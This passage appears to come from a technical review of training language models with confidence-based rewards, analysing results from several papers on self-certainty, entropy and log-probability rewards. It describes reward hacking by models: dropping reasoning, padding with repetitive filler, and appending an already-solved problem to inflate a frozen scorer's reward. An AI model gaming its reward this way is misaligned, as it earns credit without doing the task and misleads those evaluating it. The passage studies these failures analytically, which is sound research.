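The right-hand side is the expected sequence probability, so maximising agreement in this sense means rewarding probable responses.

Majority voting compares final answers, whereas this formula compares entire responses word for word. Two 200-token solutions that reach the same answer will almost never match exactly. Short responses match far more easily, so the formula favors them. Li and colleagues present it as an advantage that RLSC doesn't need to separate the answer from the reasoning, but that separation protects majority voting from this length bias.

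They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models on the AIME 2024 problems without using the answers. For each problem, the model generated 16 responses of up to 3,072 tokens at temperature 0.5. Training lasted only 10 or 20 steps. The table shows percent accuracy on benchmarks including Minerva Math (quantitative problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GSM8K | Minerva Math | GPQA Diamond |
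|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before | 3.3 | 35.6 | 73.8 | 11.4 | 19.2 |
| 1.5B after | 6.7 | 62.4 | 74.6 | 26.1 | 15.8 |
| 7B before | 13.3 | 51.4 | 84.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| 7B after | 26.7 | 72.6 | 86.3 | 32.4 | 24.1 |

Some of these gains are large, but the starting scores were unusually low. Li and colleagues say the original model "often fails to function properly" when evaluated directly, so part of the improvement probably came from learning to produce a usable answer. On GSM8K, where both models already did well, accuracy rose by two points or less. The AIME gain for the 7B model amounts to four more problems out of 30.

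Li and colleagues also report that answers got shorter on all benchmarks, but they give no response lengths. They interpret the shortening as the model learning to find answers early and avoid redundant reasoning. That may be true, but the reward favours shorter answers whether or not the omitted reasoning was redundant.

One of the paper's sample solutions still works through several steps, so training hadn't reduced the model to bare guesses. The solution's quality is hard to judge because it doesn't match the printed problem. The printed problem is to find the smallest value of a parameter for which a graph meets the line y = 2017 at least twice. The solution finds the largest value for which the graph meets every horizontal line, and the paper marks it correct. The untrained model's solution mentions both questions, which suggests that the mismatch comes from a misprint in the problem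 rather than a trick learned in training.

RLSC also used a smoothing term that may have weakened the pressure towards brevity. The training loss for a response $y$ is

$$-\left(p_{\mathrm{old}}(y) + \alpha\right)\log p_\theta(y)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the probability before the update, $p_\theta$ is the one being trained, and α is a constant such as 0.1. For the 200-token response with 0.95 per token, α is nearly 3,000 times larger than $p_{\mathrm{old}}$. Even at 0.99 per token, a 400-token response has a probability of only 0.018. Long responses therefore all received nearly the same weight, regardless of how confident the model was in them.

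Weighting every response equally gives training no consistent direction. If the samples come from the distribution being trained, as in Li and colleagues' printed algorithm, the α terms cancel out on average because the probabilities must sum to one. This leaves a push towards responses with a high $p_{\mathrm{old}}$, plus noise from the small number of samples. The push is tiny for long responses, but AdamW, the optimiser they used, rescales small gradients and could have amplified it enough to matter. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement, if any, came from rewarding confidence.

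RLSC may well have stopped training before shorter answers did serious harm. The default run by He and colleagues lasted roughly 250 updates, over ten times as long. The two also differed in how they used probabilities. GRPO turns even a lead of 0.0059 to 0.00046 into a large advantage, whereas RLSC used the raw probabilities and added a much larger smoothing constant. Li and colleagues say that early experiments were stable over a wide range of settings, but they left a full study of the constant to future work, so the effects of short training and smoothing have not been separated.

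### Dividing by length

The obvious fix is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. The 20-token and 200-token responses then get the same score, because both have an average probability of 0.95 per token. In Huang and colleagues' selection experiments, this version generally produced larger gains than the raw log-probability.

Those experiments only involved choosing among existing responses, but in training the policy can change its responses to raise the new score. Suppose it adds 200 predictable tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, to the 200-token response. The sequence probability falls from 0.000035 to about 0.000005, but the average probability per token (the geometric mean) rises from 0.95 to 0.97. With length normalisation, predictable additions therefore raise the reward, which is how Zhao and colleagues' run with mean log-probability went wrong.

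*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) shows the same exchange in a different task, where a program checked whether responses followed instructions. Responses that earned a positive reward from the checker also received a bonus for their average token likelihood under a fixed reference model. The researchers hoped the bonus would preserve the quality of the writing.

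| | Before training | After training with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-likelihood per token | −1.50 | −0.68 |
| Response length in tokens | 485 | 1,677 |
| Share of distinct two-token sequences | 0.713 | 0.177 |
| Response quality score | 3.98 | 1.91 |

The policy raised the bonus by writing long, repetitive responses, even though it received the bonus only when a response satisfied the checker. Multiplying each average by the corresponding length gives a rough total log-likelihood of −730 before training and −1,140 after. Rewarding the total instead of the average would therefore have discouraged this change.

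A compromise, such as dividing the total log-probability by the square root of the length, doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy can then raise its score both by cutting ordinary reasoning and by adding filler. If 200 tokens have a log-probability of −0.05 each, the total is −10 and the score is −0.71. Cutting half of the tokens improves the score to −0.50. Adding 200 tokens of near-certain repetition instead, at −0.001 each, improves it to −0.51.

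With full normalisation, cutting text of average confidence no longer raises the reward, but cutting text of below-average confidence still does. Jin and colleagues saw responses shrink in several of their runs on code.

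## Shortened reasoning under length-normalised rewards

Dividing a confidence reward by length removes the direct penalty on each extra token, but it did not preserve long reasoning in programming. Jin and colleagues took a model that reasons at length before it writes code and trained it with four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens. Within 100 updates, its responses were more than 85% shorter.

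### The code experiment

The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning samples to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The training set contained 6,753 competitive programming problems. Each update used 64 of them, with 16 responses per problem, a limit of 8,192 tokens per response and no KL penalty. One pass through the data took about 105 updates.

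The four rewards were self-certainty, negative mean token entropy, mean log-probability and probability disparity. Probability disparity is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the response. In the four-token example from earlier, the gap is 0.97 − 0.01 = 0.96 at position 1 and 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 at position 2, for an average of 0.53. As a control, Jin and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO and a reward for passing test cases.

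| | Early in training | Step 100, confidence rewards | Step 100, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Trajectory entropy (lower is more confident) | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Self-certainty | 23.8 | 30.6–36.2 | 24.5 |
| Reasoning-token density | 12.5 | 4.2–5.3 | 11.4 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

The model became far more confident and wrote much less under every confidence reward. Repetition rose by a factor of 17 to 30, but from almost nothing, so filler seems to have played a small part at this stage.

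Jin and colleagues describe their measure of reasoning tokens as a density in one place and a count in another, so its fall should be interpreted with care. A count would fall simply because responses got shorter. In the control run, responses became 27% shorter but the figure fell by only 9%, which suggests that it is a density. If so, the confidence-trained models used fewer than half as many reasoning words per token, and their responses were also much shorter than before.

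### Shortening under accuracy rewards

The control matters because reasoning can also shrink when models are rewarded for accuracy. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO at Meta to train models to judge whether content violated a policy. When they rewarded only the final label, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. Some explanations were nearly empty, followed by only "true" or "false".

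GRPO also shortened responses at Netflix, where Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to apply internal safety and quality guidelines. On a task about sensitive queries, responses fell from about 300 tokens to 170, and macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives both classes equal weight, fell from 0.805 to 0.749. The researchers attribute the shortening to guessing, because the model could earn the reward at least as easily by giving the label immediately as by reasoning first.

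The test-case reward left most of the reasoning in place in the code experiment, probably because a program that passes a set of tests is harder to guess than a yes-or-no label. This result also shows that the training setup, with its token limit and no KL penalty, wasn't enough to push responses below 1,100 tokens without the confidence rewards.

### Accuracy rose briefly, then fell

Jin and colleagues tracked accuracy on 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, averaging over four programs per problem. The control run reached 15.4% at step 100. The runs trained with confidence rewards peaked at about the same accuracy and then declined.

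| Reward | Peak accuracy | Step | Late accuracy | Step | Late response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% | 30 | 13.9% | 160 | about 8,100 |
| Mean log-probability | 15.1% | 50 | 13.9% | 170 | about 8,000 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% | 40 | 13.3% | 150 | about 8,180 |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% | 50 | 9.3% | 200 | under 650 |

The peak of 16.6% comes from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs, and with 1,116 programs per measurement, chance alone could account for its 1.2-point lead over the control. The drop to 9.3% under self-certainty is much too large for chance to explain.

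The last column is surprising because responses under all four rewards were about 1,000 tokens or shorter at step 100, yet 50 to 70 updates later, responses under three of the rewards nearly filled the 8,192-token limit. The paper reports the short lengths in its main text and the long ones in an appendix, without connecting them. For token entropy and mean log-probability, the peak accuracies and their timing match in the two accounts, so these are probably the same runs. If so, the policy first dropped its reasoning and then padded the remaining response.

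Accuracy didn't collapse entirely in the padded runs, perhaps because the model still wrote its program before the filler. The tests check only the program.

### Why dividing by length didn't help

Cutting hesitant reasoning raises the score because the reward averages confidence over every word, and confidence is lower in that reasoning than in the finished program. Several next words are plausible when a model is comparing two approaches or deciding whether to check its work, whereas most of the program follows from decisions already made.

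As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that 7,000 tokens of reasoning have a mean entropy of 0.6 and that the 300-token answer after them has a mean entropy of 0.1. The average for the whole response is

$$\frac{7{,}000 \times 0.6 + 300 \times 0.1}{7{,}300} = 0.58$$

If the model keeps only 500 tokens of reasoning, the average falls to 0.41, although no individual token has become more predictable.

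| Reasoning tokens kept | Mean entropy of the response |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | 0.579 |
| 6,000 | 0.576 |
| 1,500 | 0.517 |
| 500 | 0.413 |
| 0 | 0.100 |

The incentive to shorten reasoning is tiny at first. Cutting it from 7,000 tokens to 6,000 improves the average by 0.003, which ordinary variation between responses would easily hide. Cutting it from 1,500 to 500 improves the average by 0.104, about 30 times as much. If this account is right, the shortening should start slowly and then accelerate.

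The runs give some support for this. Under probability disparity, trajectory entropy fell from about 1.05 to between 0.76 and 0.80 in the first 50 updates, then to about 0.13 by step 105. But a policy can also lower its entropy by becoming more certain of the same text, as sharpening predicts. The reported averages mix the two effects. Scoring the shortened responses with the starting model would help separate them, because its probabilities don't change during training.

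The same arithmetic suggests why padding came later. A 7,300-token response has room for only 892 more tokens under the limit. Filling that space with repetition at an entropy of 0.01 would lower the average from 0.58 to 0.52, a smaller drop than the model gets by cutting its reasoning to 500 tokens. After that cut, the response is 800 tokens long and has room for 7,392 tokens of filler, which would lower the average from 0.41 to 0.05.

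However, when Jin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, responses under all the confidence rewards again became short, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

### Whether the early gains came from finishing in time

The token limit may explain the early rise in accuracy. Responses averaged 7,300 tokens under a limit of 8,192, so many must have come close to the limit or hit it. A response that is cut off before the program is finished fails the tests, however good its reasoning was. Even a modest cut in length could therefore raise accuracy without the model getting better at programming.

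Confidence rewards would encourage this. In the illustration, a response that reaches the limit while still reasoning has a mean entropy of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for one that finishes, because the latter includes the predictable program. For a while, then, rewarding confidence also favours correct responses.

If this explains the gain, the gain should shrink when the model can use more tokens. Jin and colleagues also evaluated their models with a limit of about 16,000 tokens. At step 80, the model trained on test cases solved 17.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 14.7% for the model trained on mean log-probability and 14.0% for the model trained on token entropy. On AIME 2024, the higher limit raised the control's accuracy from 25.2% to 28.6%. The confidence-trained models stopped benefiting from it at later checkpoints because their responses had become too short to use the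 extra tokens.

The best comparison would be between the starting model and the token-entropy model at its step-30 peak, both with the longer limit. The figures the paper discusses come from later in training, but it offers a rough substitute in the random-reward run that Jin and colleagues included when they trained with the longer limit.

| Trained with the longer limit | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|
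| Test cases | 18.5% |
| Random reward | 15.2% |
| Best of the four confidence rewards | 14.5% |

With a larger token limit, the confidence rewards did no better than a random reward, while the test cases still helped. On AIME 2024, the random reward scored 27.5%, higher than all four confidence rewards. This fits the idea that the early gains at 8,192 tokens came largely from finishing within the limit, but it doesn't prove it, because a confidence-trained model could have gained something early in training and lost it by the end.

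### Lost reasoning in mathematics

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) allows a more direct check because it counts correct answers separately from correctly presented ones. The study trained several Qwen models on the MATH dataset, using self-certainty, negative mean token entropy and mean log-probability as rewards. Its setup was close to Intuitor's, but with eight responses per problem instead of seven.

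The benchmark score counted an answer only if the model put it in a box, as the prompt required. The table shows what happened to the MATH500 answers of Qwen2.5-3B, whose scores match those of the self-certainty run.

| Step | Right and boxed | Right but not boxed | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The score rose by 28 problems in the first 20 updates, but the model found two fewer right answers. All of the gain came from presenting answers properly. Over the next 20 updates it lost 28 right answers, and the score returned to where it had started. (The paper gives the final total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261. The totals for right and wrong answers are evidently swapped.)

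A model may leave its answer unboxed because it ignores the instruction to box it or because it runs out of tokens. Zhang and colleagues show three solutions in which Qwen3-1.7B ran out of tokens. In two of them, the model found the right answer but kept checking it and hit the 3,072-token limit before boxing it.

One of these problems asks for the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by x² − 1. After 40 updates on the token entropy reward, the model solved it briefly and correctly. After 80, it set up the problem correctly but added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x to get −5x instead of −13x, and boxed the wrong answer without checking it. Substituting x = 1 would have exposed the mistake, since the polynomial equals −10 there and the boxed remainder equals −2. The researchers chose this single example, but it shows how checking less could help the model at first and harm it later.

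They also measured how often responses to MATH500 contained any of 14 words that typically mark doubt or a change of direction, such as "but", "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The models tend to be uncertain at these words, so a reward for confidence should discourage their use. With self-certainty as the reward, the words became less frequent in all four models measured.

| Model | Step 0 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
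|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.054 | 0.041 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

Using such words less often doesn't always hurt accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, kept improving through most or all of the 80 updates, depending on the reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model with strong knowledge of a field needs less explicit deliberation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also started at just 26.5% on GSM8K, so it had a lot to gain from learning to present its answers.

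The two Qwen3 models provide another test of the token limit, because Zhang and colleagues allowed 3,072 tokens on MATH500 but 20,480 on AIME 2025. These are the accuracies under the token entropy reward:

| Model | MATH500 before | Best | Step 80 | AIME 2025 before | Best | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.587 | 0.748 | 0.702 | 0.269 | 0.308 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.591 | 0.798 | 0.788 | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.308 |

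Both models kept most of their improvement to the end under the tight limit but finished well below where they had started under the generous one, as one would expect if training made them brief at the expense of their reasoning. The evidence is limited, though. The AIME scores are all multiples of 1/26, which suggests a test of only 26 problems, so Qwen3-4B's decline would amount to five problems. AIME problems are also harder, so they may need long reasoning whatever the limit.

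### Why the same rewards led to padding elsewhere

In experiments by Zhao and colleagues and by He and colleagues, averaged rewards had made responses longer. The starting model may be one reason they grew longer rather than shorter. A verbose reasoning model can raise its average by deleting thousands of uncertain tokens, but a base model has few to delete, and adding repetition may be the easiest way to raise its average.

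The closest comparison is with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which padded its responses in He and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues used the same two entropy-type rewards on Qwen3-1.7B, and the solutions printed in their paper became shorter. They classify Qwen3-1.7B as a base model, but its name lacks the "Base" suffix, and its long, self-correcting solutions look like those of a model already trained to reason. It used words of doubt and redirection about eight times as often as Qwen2.5-3B. The difference in starting models might explain the opposite results, but the experiments also differed in their training problems, KL penalty and length.

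Other results fit this explanation less well. Jin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model that wasn't built for long reasoning, and its responses got steadily shorter under all four rewards. Programming tasks may themselves encourage shorter responses, since a model can drop its explanation and still have a complete, predictable program.

Qwen2.5-3B is harder to explain. Its responses tended to lengthen under the token entropy reward in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but when Zhang and colleagues used that reward with the same training data and a similar setup, the run collapsed within 40 updates. They describe such collapses as a sudden, drastic fall in response length with extremely large gradients, which looks more like training breaking down than a policy gradually learning to produce shorter responses.

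The stage of training probably also matters. If the long and short responses in the code experiment come from the same runs, a single model went from deleting reasoning to padding its responses under an unchanged reward. One could test this directly by training Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same problems with the same reward and token limit, and recording length and repetition throughout training.

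The damage varied even among reasoning models. When Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the longer token limit, self-certainty gave the best score on LiveCodeBench v5, at 41.5% compared with 34.6% for test cases. The lead appeared early and lasted until the run ended at step 105. Responses also stayed longer under self-certainty and token entropy than under the other two rewards.

Jin and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently capable model can learn from confidence without severe collapse. Size alone can't explain why a model avoids collapse, because the 7B programming model did collapse. The advantage also disappeared on the newer problems in LiveCodeBench v6, where training with self-certainty gave a score of 26.3%, against 26.5% with test cases. Zhang and colleagues found that training with self-certainty lowered Qwen3-4B's MATH500 score from 0.591 to 0.522 within 40 updates. The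 v5 result is an exception to the pattern, but it comes from one run on one benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues propose, more generally, that confidence rewards help models that start with high entropy. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with a starting entropy of 0.489 or more improved clearly, while those at 0.436 and below improved little or not at all. However, entropy may not be the cause, because mixing in more of the instruction-tuned model also makes the mixture better at following the answer format, which leaves less room for the early gain.

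### Whether confidence still identified correct programs

Confidence rewards depend on the model being more confident in correct responses than in wrong ones. Jin and colleagues checked this after 105 updates by generating eight programs for each LiveCodeBench v5 problem and comparing the confidence of those that passed with those that failed. They summarised the difference with the rank-biserial correlation, which is the share of pairs in which the correct program has higher confidence minus the share in which the wrong one does. If the correct program has higher confidence in 70% of pairs and the wrong one in 30%, the correlation is 0.4. A value of zero means that confidence does not help distinguish correct programs from wrong ones.

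Training on self-certainty raised confidence in correct and incorrect programs alike, and all four confidence measures separated the two less well than after training on test cases. The other three rewards had the same effect. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, even a reward that no longer identifies correct programs keeps changing the policy.

The comparison has two weaknesses. It omits the starting model, so some of the gap could come from test-case training improving the separation rather than confidence training eroding it. It also pools programs from different problems, so easy problems could account for much of the correlation, as in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Calculating the correlation separately for each problem would better measure how useful the reward still was to GRPO.

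## Appending a solved problem to satisfy a frozen scorer

Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty was more stable than token entropy in their mathematics experiments with an online scorer. When they trained a policy on self-certainty scores from a frozen scorer, the policy learned to raise its reward by answering the question and then adding a second, already solved problem.

### The same training with two scorers

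Zhao and colleagues compared a run with a frozen scorer to one with an online scorer. Each update used 224 responses instead of the usual 896, which would be 32 problems at the usual seven responses per problem.

Around the 100th update, the policy with the frozen scorer began appending the extra problem. Its validation accuracy collapsed as its responses suddenly got much longer. With the online scorer, neither happened and training stayed stable. Zhao and colleagues conclude that an online scorer prevents this kind of exploitation because the reward changes along with the policy.

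The smaller batches make the timing hard to compare with the main experiment. A hundred updates of 224 responses come to 22,400 responses, which the main experiment generated in 25 updates. The exploitation therefore appeared less than halfway through the 7,500 training problems, but after more updates than the 58 in the main experiment. A frozen scorer might have caused no trouble in a run of 58 updates, or it might have failed sooner with the larger batches.

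### What one pair of runs can establish

Zhao and colleagues don't report how many times they ran either version, or which model they used for this comparison (their default was Qwen2.5-3B). There appears to be no published replication. The result is therefore best treated as one observation of each condition.

An experiment outside language modelling shows why repeated runs matter. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning agents in simulated environments, froze a learned reward model and kept training the policy on it. In one random seed of a continuous-control task, the policy drove the predicted reward far above anything achievable while its true performance collapsed. This didn't happen in the other seeds, so the effect on average performance was small and not statistically significant. Someone who ran only one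 seed could have concluded that freezing the reward model was either disastrous or harmless, depending on the seed.

The Intuitor comparison also doesn't measure how much faster a policy exploits a frozen scorer than an online one. According to the figure's caption, the policy "rapidly exploits" the frozen scorer, but the paper reports no exploitation in the online run, so a ratio can't be calculated. An online run stopped before update 500 would look the same whether exploitation would have begun at update 500 or never.

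The paper doesn't include an example of an appended problem or report what share of responses contained one. "Already solved" could mean a familiar textbook exercise whose solution the model had memorised, or a problem the policy wrote out together with its solution. The paper also doesn't give separate scores for the original answer and the added text. The added text probably raised the average, since the reward depended only on that average and the policy kept adding the text, but separate scores would have confirmed it.

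It is also unclear why accuracy fell. The policy may have stopped solving the original problem properly. Or the validation software may have graded the last boxed answer in each response, which belonged to the appended problem, and so marked correct solutions to the original as wrong. Zhao and colleagues don't say which answer it graded. In Jin and colleagues' padded runs, where the tests checked only the program, accuracy fell by just a few points. Grading the first answer separately would show whether the policy had become worse at solving the original problems.

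The policy probably didn't have to discover the behaviour from scratch, because before any training Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the given problem and go straight on to an unrelated one. This tendency grew during training with the original settings, even though Intuitor's scorer is online. A base model learns from documents such as worksheets and textbooks, where one exercise often follows another, so it naturally continues with a new problem. The prompt for Qwen2.5-3B told the model to stop immediately after the boxed answer, perhaps because that model had the same tendency.

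Zhao and colleagues also cite their MATH500 comparison of confidence in right and wrong answers as evidence that the online scorer is safe. That comparison didn't include the policy from the frozen run, so it provides little evidence about the effect of freezing. Scoring the responses from both runs with both scorers throughout training would be more informative. If the padded responses also scored higher with the online scorer, the online run may have stayed stable only because its policy never sampled enough of them.

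### How the extra problem raises the reward

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 200-token answer has a self-certainty of 20, and the policy appends a 300-token problem and solution that average 26. The average for the whole response becomes

$$\frac{200 \times 20 + 300 \times 26}{500} = 23.6$$

The first 200 tokens are exactly as they were, right or wrong, but the reward is 3.6 higher.

In a group where the other three responses score 20, the mean is 20.9 and the population standard deviation is 1.56.

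| Response | Self-certainty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 20 | −0.58 |
| Ordinary answer | 20 | −0.58 |
| Ordinary answer | 20 | −0.58 |
| Answer with an appended problem | 23.6 | +1.73 |

GRPO therefore reinforces the whole padded response, including the original answer, even if that answer is wrong. It also discourages all three ordinary answers, even if they are right.

The most important token is the one straight after the boxed answer. An ordinary response has an end marker there, and the padded one starts a new problem. Intuitor's version of GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token has a weight of 1.73/500, or 0.0035, in the padded response and −0.58/200, or −0.0029, in an ordinary one. Together, the three ordinary responses push against the end marker with a weight of 0.0087, 2.5 times the padded response's push towards continuing, so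 most of the pressure to keep writing comes from penalising the responses that stopped.

If the added text keeps its average of 26, more of it always raises the score, up to the 3,072-token limit in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments.

| Tokens appended | Self-certainty of the response |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 |
| 100 | 22.0 |
| 300 | 23.6 |
| 1,000 | 25.0 |
| 2,872 | 25.6 |

This fits the sharp rise in length, though the early tokens bring most of the gain.

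Not every extra problem would work, because a new problem statement can be hard to predict when nothing before it determines its names and numbers. If a 60-token statement averages 15, the 240-token solution has to average 28.75 to bring the whole passage up to 26. A familiar exercise would mostly avoid this difficulty, since the scorer could predict both the statement and the solution. The policy would therefore probably settle on a few stock problems, which samples from the run could confirm.

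The change could also seem sudden even if the incentive had been there from the start. GRPO can't reinforce an appended problem until the policy samples one. If one response in 1,000 contains an appended problem, then at 224 responses per update, one will appear only about once every four or five updates. Once the share reaches one in 20, about ten of the 32 groups in each update contain at least one. Each increase gives GRPO more examples to reinforce, so appended problems can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. The timing also depends on the initial share and the learning rate, so this arithmetic doesn't predict a change at step 100 in particular.

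### Why a fixed target invites exploitation

A frozen scorer always gives the same response the same score, so a padded answer that scores 23.6 at update 100 will still score 23.6 at update 1,000. The policy can't improve that score by becoming more certain of the same answer, because its own probabilities don't enter the calculation. It can raise its average reward only by writing different text, so training becomes a search for text that is predictable to the starting model.

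With an online scorer, the scores of ordinary answers can rise too. If the policy becomes more confident and its ordinary answers' average score rises from 20 to 26, appending text that averages 26 no longer gains anything. This might explain why the online run stayed stable.

But the policy can also become more confident in the appended text, so updating the scorer may not close the gap between padded and ordinary responses. If the score for the appended text rises from 26 to 32 while the score for ordinary answers rises to 26, the padded response still leads by 3.6. Zhao and colleagues don't report how either score moved, so their explanation that the reward changes along with the policy is plausible but untested.

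The paper acknowledges that training with a frozen scorer made performance worse over time. For larger experiments, it suggests updating the scorer periodically or alternating between frozen and online scoring, but it doesn't test either.

### How little the KL penalty restrains the policy

The formula that He and colleagues use for the optimal policy, $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, shows how much the KL penalty would constrain the policy if training reached the optimum. The formula suits a frozen scorer because $r(y)$ stays fixed during training. With an online scorer, the reward depends on the policy, so the right-hand side changes as the policy does.

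At the optimum, the ratio between the probabilities of a padded response and an ordinary one is their original ratio multiplied by exp(3.6/β), using the gap of 3.6 from the example above. Suppose that the starting model writes one padded response for every million ordinary ones:

| β | Multiplier exp(3.6/β) | Padded share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 0.004% |
| 0.26 | about 1 million | about half |
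| 0.1 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ | practically all |
| 0.005 | about 10³¹³ | practically all |
| 0.0005 | about 10³¹²⁷ | practically all |

The last two rows use the two conflicting values of β given in the Intuitor paper. The discrepancy makes no practical difference here, since both values are far too small to offset a gap of 3.6. Even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the starting model's responses were padded, the optimum would still consist almost entirely of padded responses.

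GRPO doesn't follow this formula exactly, because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In the example group, this turns the reward gap of 3.6 into an advantage gap of 2.31. At β = 0.005, the exponent falls from 720 to a still enormous 462. The normalisation can also make a small reward gap matter as much as a large one, as with repetitive filler.

Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, analyse what the normalisation does to the final policy. They leave out clipping and look for a policy that further GRPO training would not change. In their version of the objective, the net push on a response $y$ with advantage $A(y)$ is

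$$A(y) - \beta\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)$$

The bracket cannot exceed one, so the penalty resists an increase in a response's probability with a strength of at most β. In the example, the advantage pushes the probability up with a strength of 1.73, about 350 times the penalty's maximum of 0.005.

The policy stops changing only when the advantage has become tiny. This happens when nearly every response in the group is padded, because a padded response then scores close to the average. If a share $p$ of responses is padded and the groups are very large, the padded responses have an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, regardless of the gap in raw scores. The penalty balances this only when $p$ is greater than $1/(1+\beta^2)$. That means more than 99.997% of responses at β = 0.005, and more than 99.8% at β = 0.04, which Vojnovic and Yun give as the default in the training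 library TRL.

These calculations describe where training would end, but a real run may stop long before that, and the penalty can also affect training before then. In Zhao and colleagues' online experiments, moderate values of β gave the best accuracy, possibly because the penalty limits random drift, where positive and negative advantages largely cancel out. The penalty is much less effective against an output that consistently scores above the rest of its group. A frozen run with a much larger β would test this, but Zhao and colleagues don't report one.

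### Comparison with learned reward models

Zhao and colleagues present the frozen run as an example of over-optimisation, a problem researchers had already studied in learned reward models. A reward model is a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a larger "gold" reward model so they could measure true quality at any point. They trained a second model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels and optimised a policy against the proxy.

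At first the proxy score and the gold score rose together. With further optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the gold score with

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data behind it. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and then declines. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, it peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back at its starting level by about 55.

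With the frozen confidence scorer, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy optimises a fixed stand-in for quality, and quality eventually falls. A KL penalty may also be of little help here. In their reinforcement learning experiments, adding one let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score at that divergence.

Their work also helps explain why a frozen scorer had seemed safe in Kang and colleagues' selection experiments. Choosing the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, known as best-of-$n$ sampling, also optimises against a fixed scorer, but it can shift the distribution of responses by a KL divergence of at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or 3.2 for the 64 responses that Kang and colleagues drew. If one response in 10,000 contains an appended problem, a set of 64 will include such a response less than 1% of the time. Reinforcement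 learning has no such limit, because each update changes what the policy samples next.

The analogy fails in one important respect because a learned reward model is trained to predict the quality being measured, so more labels can reduce its errors. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) presents a newer scaling law that relates performance to the amount of preference data as well as the KL divergence. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. A frozen confidence scorer cannot improve this way. Nobody trained it to recognise correct answers, and its score for an appended problem would be the same however many labelled solutions were available.

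The fitted curves can't be applied directly to Intuitor either. Their horizontal axis is KL divergence, but Zhao and colleagues report the number of updates before the policy failed, without saying how far it had moved from the starting model. Gao and colleagues' curve also declines smoothly, whereas accuracy in the frozen run dropped abruptly.

Research on learned rewards gives further reason to doubt that freezing the scorer is the only problem. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these algorithms over-optimise too, and that the same kind of curve fits how often GPT-4 judged their outputs better than human answers. Correcting for length didn't stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

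Updating a reward model can remove a protection against reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* froze its reward model because one that kept learning from the observed rewards would have learned to predict the bonus that the agent was exploiting. That model learned from an external reward signal, whereas Intuitor's scorer changes only because the policy does. But an online confidence scorer could fail in a similar way if training makes the policy more confident in the same outputs it has learned to exploit.

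## Exploitation when the scorer is updated with the policy

Zhao and colleagues concluded that an online scorer prevents reward exploitation, but their first attempt to train Qwen2.5-7B casts doubt on this. Training with Intuitor strengthened the model's tendency to go on to an unrelated problem, even though the scorer was online.

### Qwen2.5-7B and the unrelated problem

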